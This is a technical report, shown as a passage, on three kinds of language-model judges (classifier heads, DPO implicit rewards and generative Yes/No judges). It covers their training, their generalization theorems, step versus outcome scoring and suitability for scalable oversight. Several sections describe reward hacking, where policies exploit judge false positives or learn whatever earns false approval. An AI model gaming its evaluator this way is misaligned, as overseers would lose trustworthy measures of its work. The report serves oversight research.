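# Classifier heads, likelihood scores and generative judges: how each generalizes and how well each suits scalable oversight

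## Three ways to get a score from a language model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text, then train it further on judgements about which of its answers are good. People can supply those judgements, but far too slowly for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and shifts toward the ones that score well. Developers therefore have a second language model do the scoring. This second model is called a *reward model* when its scores train another model, a *verifier* when it checks whether solutions are right or wrong, and an *evaluation metric* or *LLM-as-a-judge* when its scores only measure quality. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that much of this is one task that separate groups of researchers study under different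 names. This report uses *judge* for all of these scoring models and *policy* for the model whose answers the judge scores.

A program can score some work without a judge model, by running tests on code or comparing a final number with the known answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that such checkers typically need a ground-truth answer and that many give feedback only on the end of a solution. A learned judge can score answers to new questions without an answer key. A judge that sees only the question and the candidate answer is called *reference-free*. Anyone overseeing work on problems that nobody has yet solved has to rely on this kind of judge.

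A language model can produce a score in three main ways. A *classifier head* computes a number from the model's internal state. An *implicit reward* compares the probabilities that two models assign to the answer. A *generative judge* gives a verdict in words, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning.

### What scalable oversight asks of a judge

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced scalable oversight as the problem that arises when a designer has a sound way to evaluate behaviour but it takes too many resources to use often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away candy wrappers but put stray cellphones aside. The robot can check by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask every time, so it has to find the right behaviour from limited information.

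*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) sets the harder target of supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Perhaps nobody can give the right verdict unaided in this case, whereas under the 2016 definition somebody could, given enough resources. Both conditions already apply to AI agents, which, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes, may act faster than a person can review or work outside the reviewer's expertise. Scalable oversight therefore means methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably check by themselves.

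Researchers have proposed elaborate protocols for scalable oversight, such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading developer using such protocols in production. A trained judge is a simpler option. People label work they can check, a model learns from the labels, and the developer applies that model to work people cannot check.

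*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) spells out a condition the plan depends on: good performance on the training proxy must reliably indicate good performance on the real task, even when the situation changes between training and deployment. A judge must therefore be accurate on kinds of work for which it had no labels in training, and must stay accurate while a policy adapts to its scores.

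This is hard to test because nobody can grade a judge's verdicts on work that nobody can check. Bowman and colleagues therefore use a design called *sandwiching*. They pick a task on which the model outperforms non-experts but falls short of experts. The non-experts try to supervise the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. Researchers can test a judge in a similar way, by hiding the true answers from it and then using them to grade its verdicts.

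### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Much of the training data for judges consists of *preference pairs*, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. In an invented example, the prompt is "A shop sells notebooks at 3 euros each, with 10% off any purchase of ten or more. What do twelve cost?" Answer A takes the discount off 36 euros to give 32.40, while answer B omits the discount and gives 36. A labeller prefers A, so A is $y^+$ and B is $y^-$.

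The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability that one response wins:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the judge so that this probability is high for the responses that labellers in fact preferred. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

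The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes neither. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states formally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. A judge trained this way can therefore rank two answers to the same question, but a score of 1.2 alone does not mean that an answer is correct, or even good.

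### The classifier head

Inside a language model, a neural network turns the text so far into a *hidden state*, a long vector of numbers. A final layer, the *unembedding matrix*, has one row for each token in the vocabulary and turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. To build a classifier head, developers remove that matrix and put a single vector $u$ in its place:

$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

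Here $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state after the model has processed the prompt and the whole response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, uses this design, replacing the unembedding layer of a GPT-3 model with a projection to one number.

Suppose the head scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, so the judge estimates a 69% chance that a labeller prefers A. The loss on this pair is 0.37 if the labeller preferred A and 1.17 if they preferred B, and the higher loss produces a larger update to the judge. The head outputs a score without an explanation, and running it again on the same text produces the same score.

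### The implicit reward

The second score comes out of a shortcut in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model $r$ to preference pairs. They then train the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy before this training. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

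Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about this objective, which is that an exact formula gives the best policy for any reward:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy takes each answer's original probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the formula hard to use directly. Solving it for the reward gives

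$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair carry it, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is the implicit reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains $\pi$ on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Anyone who also has the reference model can use the resulting policy as a judge.

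In the notebook example, suppose the trained model's log-likelihood exceeds the reference model's by 8 for answer A and by 4 for answer B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, so the probability that A is preferred is $\sigma(0.4) = 0.60$. A gain of 8 means that the trained model gives the answer about 3,000 times the probability that the reference model does. Because a log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, this gain makes each token in a hundred-token answer only about 8% more likely on average. Once both models are fixed, $\beta$ affects only the confidence of the comparison. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same gains would give a probability of 0.88, and A would still rank higher.

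Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a score of this form is no less expressive than a free-standing head, because every set of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can describe corresponds to an implicit reward for *some* model $\pi$. The theorem does not guarantee that a network of a given size, trained on a given set of pairs, will find that model. So if heads and implicit rewards do behave differently on new data, the difference must come from what training finds, since the form of the score doesn't limit which of these preferences it can represent.

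### The generative judge

A generative judge keeps the language model whole and asks it a question. In its simplest form the prompt contains the problem, the candidate answer and a line such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, take the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, normalize it, so that probability the model spends on other tokens does not count against the answer:

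$$s(x,y) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.72 to "Yes" and 0.18 to "No" for answer A, the score is $0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80$. The score leaves out the remaining 0.10, which is on other tokens. A judge that works this way, with no written reasoning, is a *direct-verdict judge*.

A *reasoning judge* writes an analysis, or *rationale*, before it reaches the Yes/No position. The verdict then depends on what the rationale happened to contain, and a second sample may take a different route. The usual remedy is to draw $M$ rationales $v_1, \dots, v_M$ and average:

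$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v_i)}{P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v_i) + P(\text{No}\mid x,y,v_i)}$$

Suppose four rationales about answer A lead to scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, which average 0.70. Zhang and colleagues call their version of this procedure majority voting, although it averages probabilities; a literal vote would be three to one. In this example the third rationale is mistaken, perhaps because the model misread "ten or more" as "more than twelve". On another question, the low score could come from the only rationale that identifies a real error, and the three high scores would still outweigh it in the average.

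Many generative judges compare two answers instead of grading one. The prompt contains both answers, and the verdict is "A" or "B". *Reward Auditor* (2025) defines the score as the log-probability of the verdict token. The verdict can depend on which answer comes first. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) have the judge read each pair in both orders and drop the pairs where the two verdicts favor different answers.

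The four numbers for the notebook question look alike and do not all measure the same thing.

| Judge | Result | What the number estimates | Work to score one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head | 0.69 | Chance that A beats B | One model reads question and answer |
| Implicit reward | 0.60 | Chance that A beats B | Two models read question and answer |
| Direct-verdict judge | 0.80 | Chance that A is correct | One model reads question, answer and instruction |
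| Reasoning judge, four rationales | 0.70 | Chance that A is correct | One model reads the same and writes four analyses |

The 0.80 alone is not enough to tell whether the direct-verdict judge is more confident in A than the head is. Comparing the two would require asking the judge about B as well.

### "Generative" and "discriminative"

Statisticians used "discriminative" and "generative" long before language-model judges existed, and meant something different by them. A discriminative classifier learns $p(\text{label}\mid\text{input})$ directly. A generative classifier learns the joint probability $p(\text{input}, \text{label})$, usually by modeling what inputs look like under each label, and infers the label from that. The textbook comparison between logistic regression (discriminative) and naive Bayes (generative) is in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001).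 The paper showed that the discriminative method has lower error given enough data, but the generative method may approach its own, higher error limit with much less data.

A generative judge is discriminative in that older sense, because it takes a question and an answer as input and returns a probability for a label, even if the label is the word "Yes". Writing a rationale first does not change this, because the rationale is a step between the input and the label. Of the three scores, only the implicit reward is based on the likelihood of the answer's own text. *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes its closest counterpart in the older literature, a classifier that works from likelihoods but whose final training uses a discriminative loss. DPO similarly uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train likelihoods to separate good answers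 from bad.

Ng and Jordan's result concerns a different pair of methods, so it doesn't support the claim that a generative judge needs fewer examples than a classifier head. The confusion could lead a reader who knows the result to draw that conclusion anyway.

Researchers don't use these terms consistently either. Liu and colleagues class implicit rewards as "discriminative", along with classifier heads, because both return only a number. *RRC* (2026) also divides reward models into discriminative and generative. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, mainly distinguish explicit from implicit reward models, and class the Yes-token judge as an "explicit generative reward model". *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists *Generative Verifiers* under "discriminative-generative hybrid verifiers". *J1* (2025) notes that some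 models called generative reward models write a critique and then take the score from a separate reward head. When reading a study of any of these judges, it is safer to check how the score is produced than to rely on the label.

### How developers train each kind

All of these judges can start from the same pretrained language model. Razin and colleagues stress that a head and an implicit reward can use the same data, loss and starting model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. This makes them unusually easy to compare fairly. Generative judges usually differ from heads in their training data and objective as well as their output, so a performance gap between the two can have several causes.

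The loss used to train a **classifier head** depends on the labels. Developers use the Bradley-Terry loss for preference pairs and a squared-error loss for numerical ratings. If each answer is labeled $z = 1$ for right or $z = 0$ for wrong, they convert the head's output into a probability $s$ and minimize the binary cross-entropy, $-[z \log s + (1-z)\log(1-s)]$. The resulting score is meaningful for a single answer because it estimates the chance that the answer is correct.

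The standard way to train an **implicit reward** is DPO on preference pairs. Each update raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+))$. In the notebook example the weight is 0.40. It would be 0.60 if the two rewards were swapped, so pairs that the model misorders get more weight. The trained network can still write answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a conflict between scoring and writing answers with the same network, because the reward becomes entangled with what the policy already tends to generate.

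A **direct-verdict judge** is trained by ordinary next-token prediction with a very short target. Zhang and colleagues show the model a problem and a solution, ask whether the solution is correct, and train it to answer "Yes" or "No". By default, they mix in examples of correct solutions so that the model also learns to solve problems.

In the simplest case, a **reasoning judge** needs no special training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known prompt that instructs a model to judge two answers impartially, ignore their order and length, explain itself briefly and then name a winner. To improve on prompting, developers need rationales to train the judge on, but people seldom write them.

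One solution is supervised learning on filtered rationales. A language model writes rationales judging answers whose correctness the developer already knows. The developer keeps the rationales that reach the right verdict and trains the judge to reproduce them. The filter is weak because a guess between yes and no is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues strengthen it by showing the model writing the rationales a reference solution, which makes errors easier to locate. The judge never sees that solution during training, so it learns to work without one.

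Reinforcement learning on labelled verdicts requires no example rationales. Raychev and colleagues use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the judge writes eight analyses with verdicts for each question. A correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight verdicts are correct, each correct one ends up with about +0.58 and each wrong one with about −1.73, and training shifts the judge toward the reasoning behind the six. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the group provides no training signal.

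Filtering and reinforcement learning share a weakness, which is that neither directly supervises the judge's reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) represents the judge's output as a critique followed by a verdict and marks only the verdict as supervised. A judge can therefore get full reward for a correct verdict that follows a bad argument. This does no visible harm on the training questions. It could matter a good deal on harder questions, where a person might read the critique because they can't check the verdict.

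A classifier head processes the text once, while an implicit reward requires a second model in memory. A reasoning judge has to generate its analysis token by token, and do so again for each further sample. Liu and colleagues name latency as the usual drawback of generative judges. But a developer can spend more computation on a hard case by drawing more rationales, which Zhang and colleagues point out is not possible with a head. Pairwise judging also adds computation, since comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 comparisons, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders.

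### Scoring whole solutions or single steps

*Outcome scoring* gives one score to a complete solution. *Step scoring* scores each step of the reasoning and combines the results by some rule. Any of the three methods can do either. A head can read the hidden state at the end of each step, and a generative judge can give a verdict after each step. The implicit reward can be divided among the steps because log-likelihoods add. For example, if answer A's gain of 8 consists of 3, 6 and −1 over three steps, the step rewards at $\beta = 0.1$ are 0.3, 0.6 and −0.1.

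The rule for combining step scores can change the overall score considerably. For example, four steps with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 have an average of 0.76, a product of 0.23 and a minimum of 0.3. Lee and colleagues use the minimum for their head-based step judge because they reason that one wrong step spoils a solution. Training often builds in the same assumption by counting every step after the first error as wrong. This assumption suits proofs, but it works less well for a model that makes a mistake, notices it and recovers.

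Step labels are also harder to get than outcome labels. Experts can write them at considerable expense, or a stronger language model can supply them, though it makes errors of its own. The developer can also restart the policy many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right final answer. This last method measures the *value* of a step, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from its *correctness* because a valid step can lead to a dead end.

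### Shifts, selection and reward hacking

Every judge learns from a finite set of labelled answers and then meets others. Three kinds of difference matter for what follows.

- A **token-level shift** changes the wording of responses and keeps their meaning. "The total is €32.40" becomes "You would pay thirty-two euros and forty cents", or its French translation.
- A **domain shift** changes the subject or the task. A judge that learned from general conversation now has to grade mathematics or code.
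- A **policy-induced shift** comes from the optimization itself. The policy changes in response to the judge's scores, and its answers move away from the ones on which the judge trained.

Pan and colleagues explain why a changing policy is hard to score. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ possible texts of ten tokens, so a judge's examples cover almost none of the texts it may later have to score. Even a slight rewording of an example is technically a new text. As training proceeds, the policy's outputs become less like those examples, and the judge has to extrapolate.

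The mildest form of pressure is *best-of-N*. The policy writes $N$ answers, the judge scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \underset{y_1,\dots,y_N}{\arg\max}\; s(x, y_i)$$

Picking the highest-scoring answer leaves the policy unchanged but favours answers that the judge overrates. With enough samples, a judge that looks dependable on single answers can endorse a wrong one almost every time. Suppose that a judge has a *false-positive rate* of 5%, meaning that it accepts one wrong answer in twenty, and that every answer the policy gives to a hard question is wrong. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one answer is 56% for 16 samples and over 99% for 100.

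Training the policy on the scores goes further, because the policy can learn whatever earns false approval and then produce it in every answer. In the online version of DPO that Raychev and colleagues use, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, the judge picks one, and the policy updates before writing the next pair. Rafailov and colleagues say that the KL penalty in the usual training objective keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

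*Reward hacking* occurs when the judge's score rises without a matching rise in real quality. Amodei and colleagues illustrated it with their cleaning robot, which might disable its vision if it is rewarded for an environment free of messes, so that it won't find any. Gehrmann links the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Detecting reward hacking requires a second measure of quality, independent of the first. Researchers can use correct answers where they exist. For creative writing or open-ended advice, they often use a *gold-standard judge*, a stronger model whose verdicts they treat as the truth during the experiment. The standard measure of a judge's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs it puts in the right order. This share measures correctness if the labels come from known answers, but if they come from another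 model it only measures agreement with that model, which can be high because both models make the same mistakes.

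## What can be proved about each kind of judge

A classifier head and an implicit reward can express the same preferences, so if one generalizes better to new answers, the cause must be in training. Razin and colleagues look for that cause in a single training step, which slightly adjusts the judge's weights using one preference pair. They calculate how much this step changes the score of another answer and what that change depends on.

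The calculation assumes for simplicity that the hidden states stay fixed, so training changes only the final layer, which is the vector $u$ for a head and the unembedding matrix $U$ for an implicit reward. This assumption is restrictive because developers usually train the whole network.

### How one training step moves other scores

For a head, a step on the pair $(y^+, y^-)$ adds to $u$ a small multiple of the difference between the two hidden states. The score of another answer $\bar y$, to a prompt $\bar x$, changes by

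$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g = \sigma(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+))$ is the probability the judge currently assigns to the wrong ordering. The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Suppose the preferred answer has the hidden state $(1, 0)$, the rejected one $(0, 1)$ and the new one $(0.9, 0.2)$. The preferred state minus the rejected state is $(1, -1)$, and its inner product with the new state is 0.7, so the new answer's score goes up.

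The wording of a new answer affects the head's score only through the answer's hidden state. Hidden states in pretrained models tend to reflect meaning, so training a head to score "The total is €32.40" higher can also raise its score for "You would pay thirty-two euros and forty cents", although the two sentences share no words.

An implicit reward behaves differently because a log-likelihood is a sum over tokens. The change in the reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. Each pair contributes the similarity of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

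$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

Here $a$ is the token in the new answer, and $p$ gives the model's next-token probabilities at that position. $b$ and $q$ are their counterparts in the training answer. The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Pairs with the preferred answer count positively, and pairs with the rejected answer count negatively.

Suppose a question takes one-word answers, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and "no" 0.1. A training pair prefers "yes" to "no". For the unseen answer "sure", $\rho$ is −0.48 with "yes" and −0.08 with "no". A training step on this pair therefore changes the reward for "sure" by −0.48 − (−0.08) = −0.40, in units of the step size. The reward for "yes" changes by +0.60 and the reward for "no" by −1.40.

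Training on "yes" has lowered the score of a word that means the same thing, because the probabilities of all the words must sum to one. $\rho$ is most negative when both words are likely in the same position, as synonyms often are. In longer answers, the effect can be strong enough to put a paraphrase of the preferred answer below a paraphrase of the rejected one.

### Why an implicit reward cannot rank unseen tokens

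In this example, "sure" and "never" both lose exactly 0.40, even though the model gave "never" almost no probability. The step therefore teaches the judge nothing about which of the two is the better answer. Razin and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that more training doesn't help.

The proof is short. For a one-token answer $y$, the log-probability is the inner product of that token's row $U_y$ with the prompt's hidden state $h_x$, minus a normalizing term that is the same for every token. In the difference between two rewards the normalizing term cancels. If the reference model is the model before training, with weights $U(0)$, this leaves

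$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \beta\big\langle U_{y^+} - U_{y^-},\, h_x\big\rangle - \beta\big\langle U_{y^+}(0) - U_{y^-}(0),\, h_x\big\rangle$$

The training loss depends only on these differences, so it involves only the rows of tokens that occur as training answers. Every other row has a gradient of zero and keeps its initial value. For two unseen tokens, the two terms on the right therefore stay equal and the difference stays zero. A tie counts as half a correct ranking, so accuracy on such pairs is 0.5, no matter how long training lasts or how good the hidden states are.

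A head computes its score from the hidden state after the answer token, so "sure" and "never" give it different inputs. Razin and colleagues use the known result that, in logistic regression, gradient descent turns $u$ toward the *max-margin separator*, the direction that separates preferred from rejected training answers by the widest margin. After enough training, the head correctly ranks every unseen pair that this separator ranks correctly.

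According to the theorem, the implicit reward fails whatever the hidden states are, while the head succeeds only if the hidden states place unseen good answers on the same side as the seen ones. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this condition, but in a small test with answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement, the separator computed from chat-tuned models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly.

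The theorem assumes that hidden states are fixed, that answers are one token long, and that both judges can fit the training pairs perfectly. Real answers share many tokens with the training data, so the theorem doesn't predict an accuracy of exactly 0.5 for them. Training the whole network adds architecture-dependent terms to the equations. Razin and colleagues don't analyse these terms, and rely instead on experiments in which they trained all the weights. They also note that Im and Li proved, under similar conditions, that an implicit reward can generalize well to new prompts if the possible answers stay the same. The implicit reward's weakness is with new wording, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a head to do better when the subject changes.

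### The same analysis for direct-verdict judges

A direct-verdict judge mostly avoids the implicit reward's weakness, even though it also takes its score from a token probability. An appendix by Razin and colleagues shows that this is because the judge always predicts the same few tokens, "Yes" or "No", whatever words the answer contains. The answer is only part of the prompt, so it affects the prediction only through the hidden state.

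Their formula simplifies if the judge puts all its probability on those two words. Let $\bar s$ be its current "Yes" probability for the new answer, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ its "Yes" probabilities for the good and bad training answers. One training step changes the new score by

$$\Delta \bar s = 2\eta\,\bar s\,(1-\bar s)\Big[(1-s^+)\big\langle \bar h, h^+\big\rangle - s^-\big\langle \bar h, h^-\big\rangle\Big]$$

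where $\bar h$, $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the hidden states at the point where the judge gives its verdict. As with a head, similarity to the good answer raises the score and similarity to the bad answer lowers it. The factors $1-s^+$ and $s^-$ measure how wrong the judge still is about each training answer, so it learns more from its mistakes. In the general formula, similarity to a bad answer can sometimes *raise* the score, but this requires substantial probability on tokens other than "Yes" and "No".

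On this analysis, a direct-verdict judge should handle paraphrases about as well as a classifier head does. The equations cover only the training of the verdict token. A reasoning judge also learns to write out its reasoning, one token at a time, and the equations do not describe how well that skill generalizes to new questions.

### Verifying without being able to generate

Another popular explanation for the weaker results of implicit rewards is that their task is harder. A classifier head only has to recognize good answers, while an implicit reward is a language model whose training also makes it more likely to write them. If solving a problem is harder than checking a solution, this additional task should make the implicit reward a worse judge.

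Razin and colleagues' Theorem 1 undermines this explanation. Suppose that every answer to a question is either correct or incorrect. They call a judge a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. They then construct a suitable model by multiplying the reference probability of each correct answer by the same factor and renormalizing:

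$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)} \times \begin{cases} e^{\delta/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is the previous section's formula for the best policy, with a reward of $\delta$ for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. The implicit reward is $\delta - \beta\log Z(x)$ for correct answers and $-\beta\log Z(x)$ for incorrect ones, so the judge ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. Since $Z(x)$ is greater than 1, the policy's probability of writing a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

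With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 7.4. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the new model solves it at most about seven times in a million, even though it recognizes every correct solution. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value Razin and colleagues use in their experiments, the same margin would allow a factor of about 485 million, and the bound would be useless here. The argument still holds, because a correct ranking needs only some positive margin, however small.

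The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training finds it. Razin and colleagues therefore also trained implicit rewards to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. These judges were over 99% accurate on new graphs but could not produce a single valid route.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why training a reward model and then doing reinforcement learning produces better policies than training a policy directly on the preference data. This is puzzling because passing the data through a reward model can only lose information. The paper's best-supported explanation is that a simple verifier is easy to learn, and reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that are optimal for simple verifiers. This explanation is compatible with Theorem 1, which shows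 only that the difficulty of generating answers doesn't explain why implicit rewards are less accurate *as judges*.

Token matching may not be the only cause. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs examples in which the true reward is simpler than the best policy, so a separate reward model can learn that reward from less data. Razin and colleagues object that this result depends on unusual forms of reward model and an estimation method tailored to one true reward.

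*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a failure caused by a model too small to represent the right policy, rather than by wording. Its example has one prompt, three responses and a single adjustable parameter. Changing the parameter raises the implicit reward of response 1 and lowers that of response 2 by about the same amount, while response 3 stays at zero. Suppose that the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and that nearly all training pairs compare response 1 with response 3. Training fits the difference between those two, which gives implicit rewards of about 1, −1 and 0, so response 2, the best, ranks last. A judge that could score each response freely would not have to lower response 2 to raise response 1. Large networks are far more flexible, and the example does not show how often they have the same problem.

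### How errors add up over the steps of a solution

All these results concern outcome scoring. Step scoring adds another source of error, because the judge combines many estimates. Lee and colleagues analyse how the combined error depends on the number of steps, $T$.

They write the true probability that a solution is correct as a product $c_1 c_2 \cdots c_T$, where $c_t$ is the chance that step $t$ is correct if all earlier steps are. The judge estimates each factor as $\hat c_t$ and multiplies the estimates. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

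$$\log \hat f - \log f = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\log \hat c_t - \log c_t\big)$$

The error for the whole solution is thus the sum of the errors for the steps. Each of these has a systematic part and a random part. If the random parts were independent, each with variance $\sigma^2$, their sum would have variance $\sigma^2 T$. Lee and colleagues allow for some cancellation. They assume that errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, that the covariance between closer ones is never below $-\kappa$, and that the average variance is at least $\sigma^2$, with $\sigma^2 > 2k\kappa$. It follows that

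$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\log \hat f - \log f)^2\big] \;\ge\; (\sigma^2 - 2k\kappa)\,T$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, $k = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.005$, the bound is 0.12 for a four-step solution and 1.2 for a forty-step one. Exponentiating the square roots of these bounds shows that the judge's estimate is typically off by a factor of at least 1.4 for the short solution and 3 for the long one.

Lee and colleagues add a variance $\tau^2$ per step for a reasoning judge that writes an analysis of each step, because its verdicts vary from sample to sample. This raises the lower bound to $(\sigma^2 + \tau^2 - 2k\kappa)T$. A higher lower bound does not prove a larger error, and the comparison assumes that the reasoning judge is otherwise at least as noisy as a head. If writing an analysis makes each step's estimate more accurate, the reasoning judge could still have a smaller error than the head.

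Averaging over several rationales removes some randomness but introduces an upward bias. Suppose two rationales give products of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.3. The gap between the two averages widens as the products vary more, and they vary more in longer solutions. Under an additional assumption about how the products vary, Lee and colleagues prove that the overestimate grows at least linearly with $T$, even if the judge's logarithms are correct on average.

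For outcome scoring, the expected squared error is provably at most a fixed noise variance plus the average squared bias. Neither term contains $T$, but this is largely because the proof assumes that the noise in an outcome score does not grow with the length of the solution. It does not establish how the bias depends on length. If a judge loses track of a forty-page proof, both its noise and its bias would grow with length. The theorem for step scoring is therefore better supported than the contrast with outcome scoring.

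Two other features of the theorem limit its practical implications. It assumes that a judge multiplies its step scores, but Lee and colleagues' own head-based judge takes the minimum. It also concerns the size of the error, while choosing the best of several answers requires only ranking them correctly. Because true log-probabilities are themselves sums over steps, the differences between good and bad solutions may grow with length, as the noise does.

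The most doubtful assumption is again that a solution never recovers from a mistake. Such recoveries made up 15.3% of the cases in a mathematics benchmark that Lee and colleagues used. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) drops the assumption and estimates two probabilities at each step, one that the step breaks correct reasoning and one that it repairs faulty reasoning. In the simplest version of this idea, the probability $s_t$ that the reasoning is sound after step $t$ is

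$$s_t = s_{t-1}(1 - b_t) + (1 - s_{t-1})\,m_t$$

with $b_t$ for breaking and $m_t$ for mending. If mending is impossible, this reduces to the product that Lee and colleagues analyse. If $b_t = 0.1$ and $m_t = 0.3$, an error in the previous estimate shrinks to 60% of its size with every step. Old errors fade instead of piling up, and the linear growth no longer follows.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies systems that use step scores to steer a model while it is still writing. In these systems, an early scoring error can send the whole solution the wrong way. The paper proves that a sampling method that can undo steps limits how much these errors compound. Under the paper's assumptions, this method can be exponentially faster than naive sampling.

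*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that reinforcement learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps, if the training data covers the relevant solutions well enough. That factor can be large for a long task, so step labels may still save a great deal of data in practice, which might make even noisy step scores worth having.

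### The gap between the judge's verdict and the truth

The results so far concern answers that somebody else has chosen. A policy optimized against a judge produces whatever the judge accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) analyses this case for reference-free judges that accept or reject each answer.

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate and FNR its false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a fraction $1-\text{FNR}$ of the correct answers and a fraction FPR of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is

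$$p = a\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting the true accuracy gives the judge-truth gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \;\le\; 1-a$$

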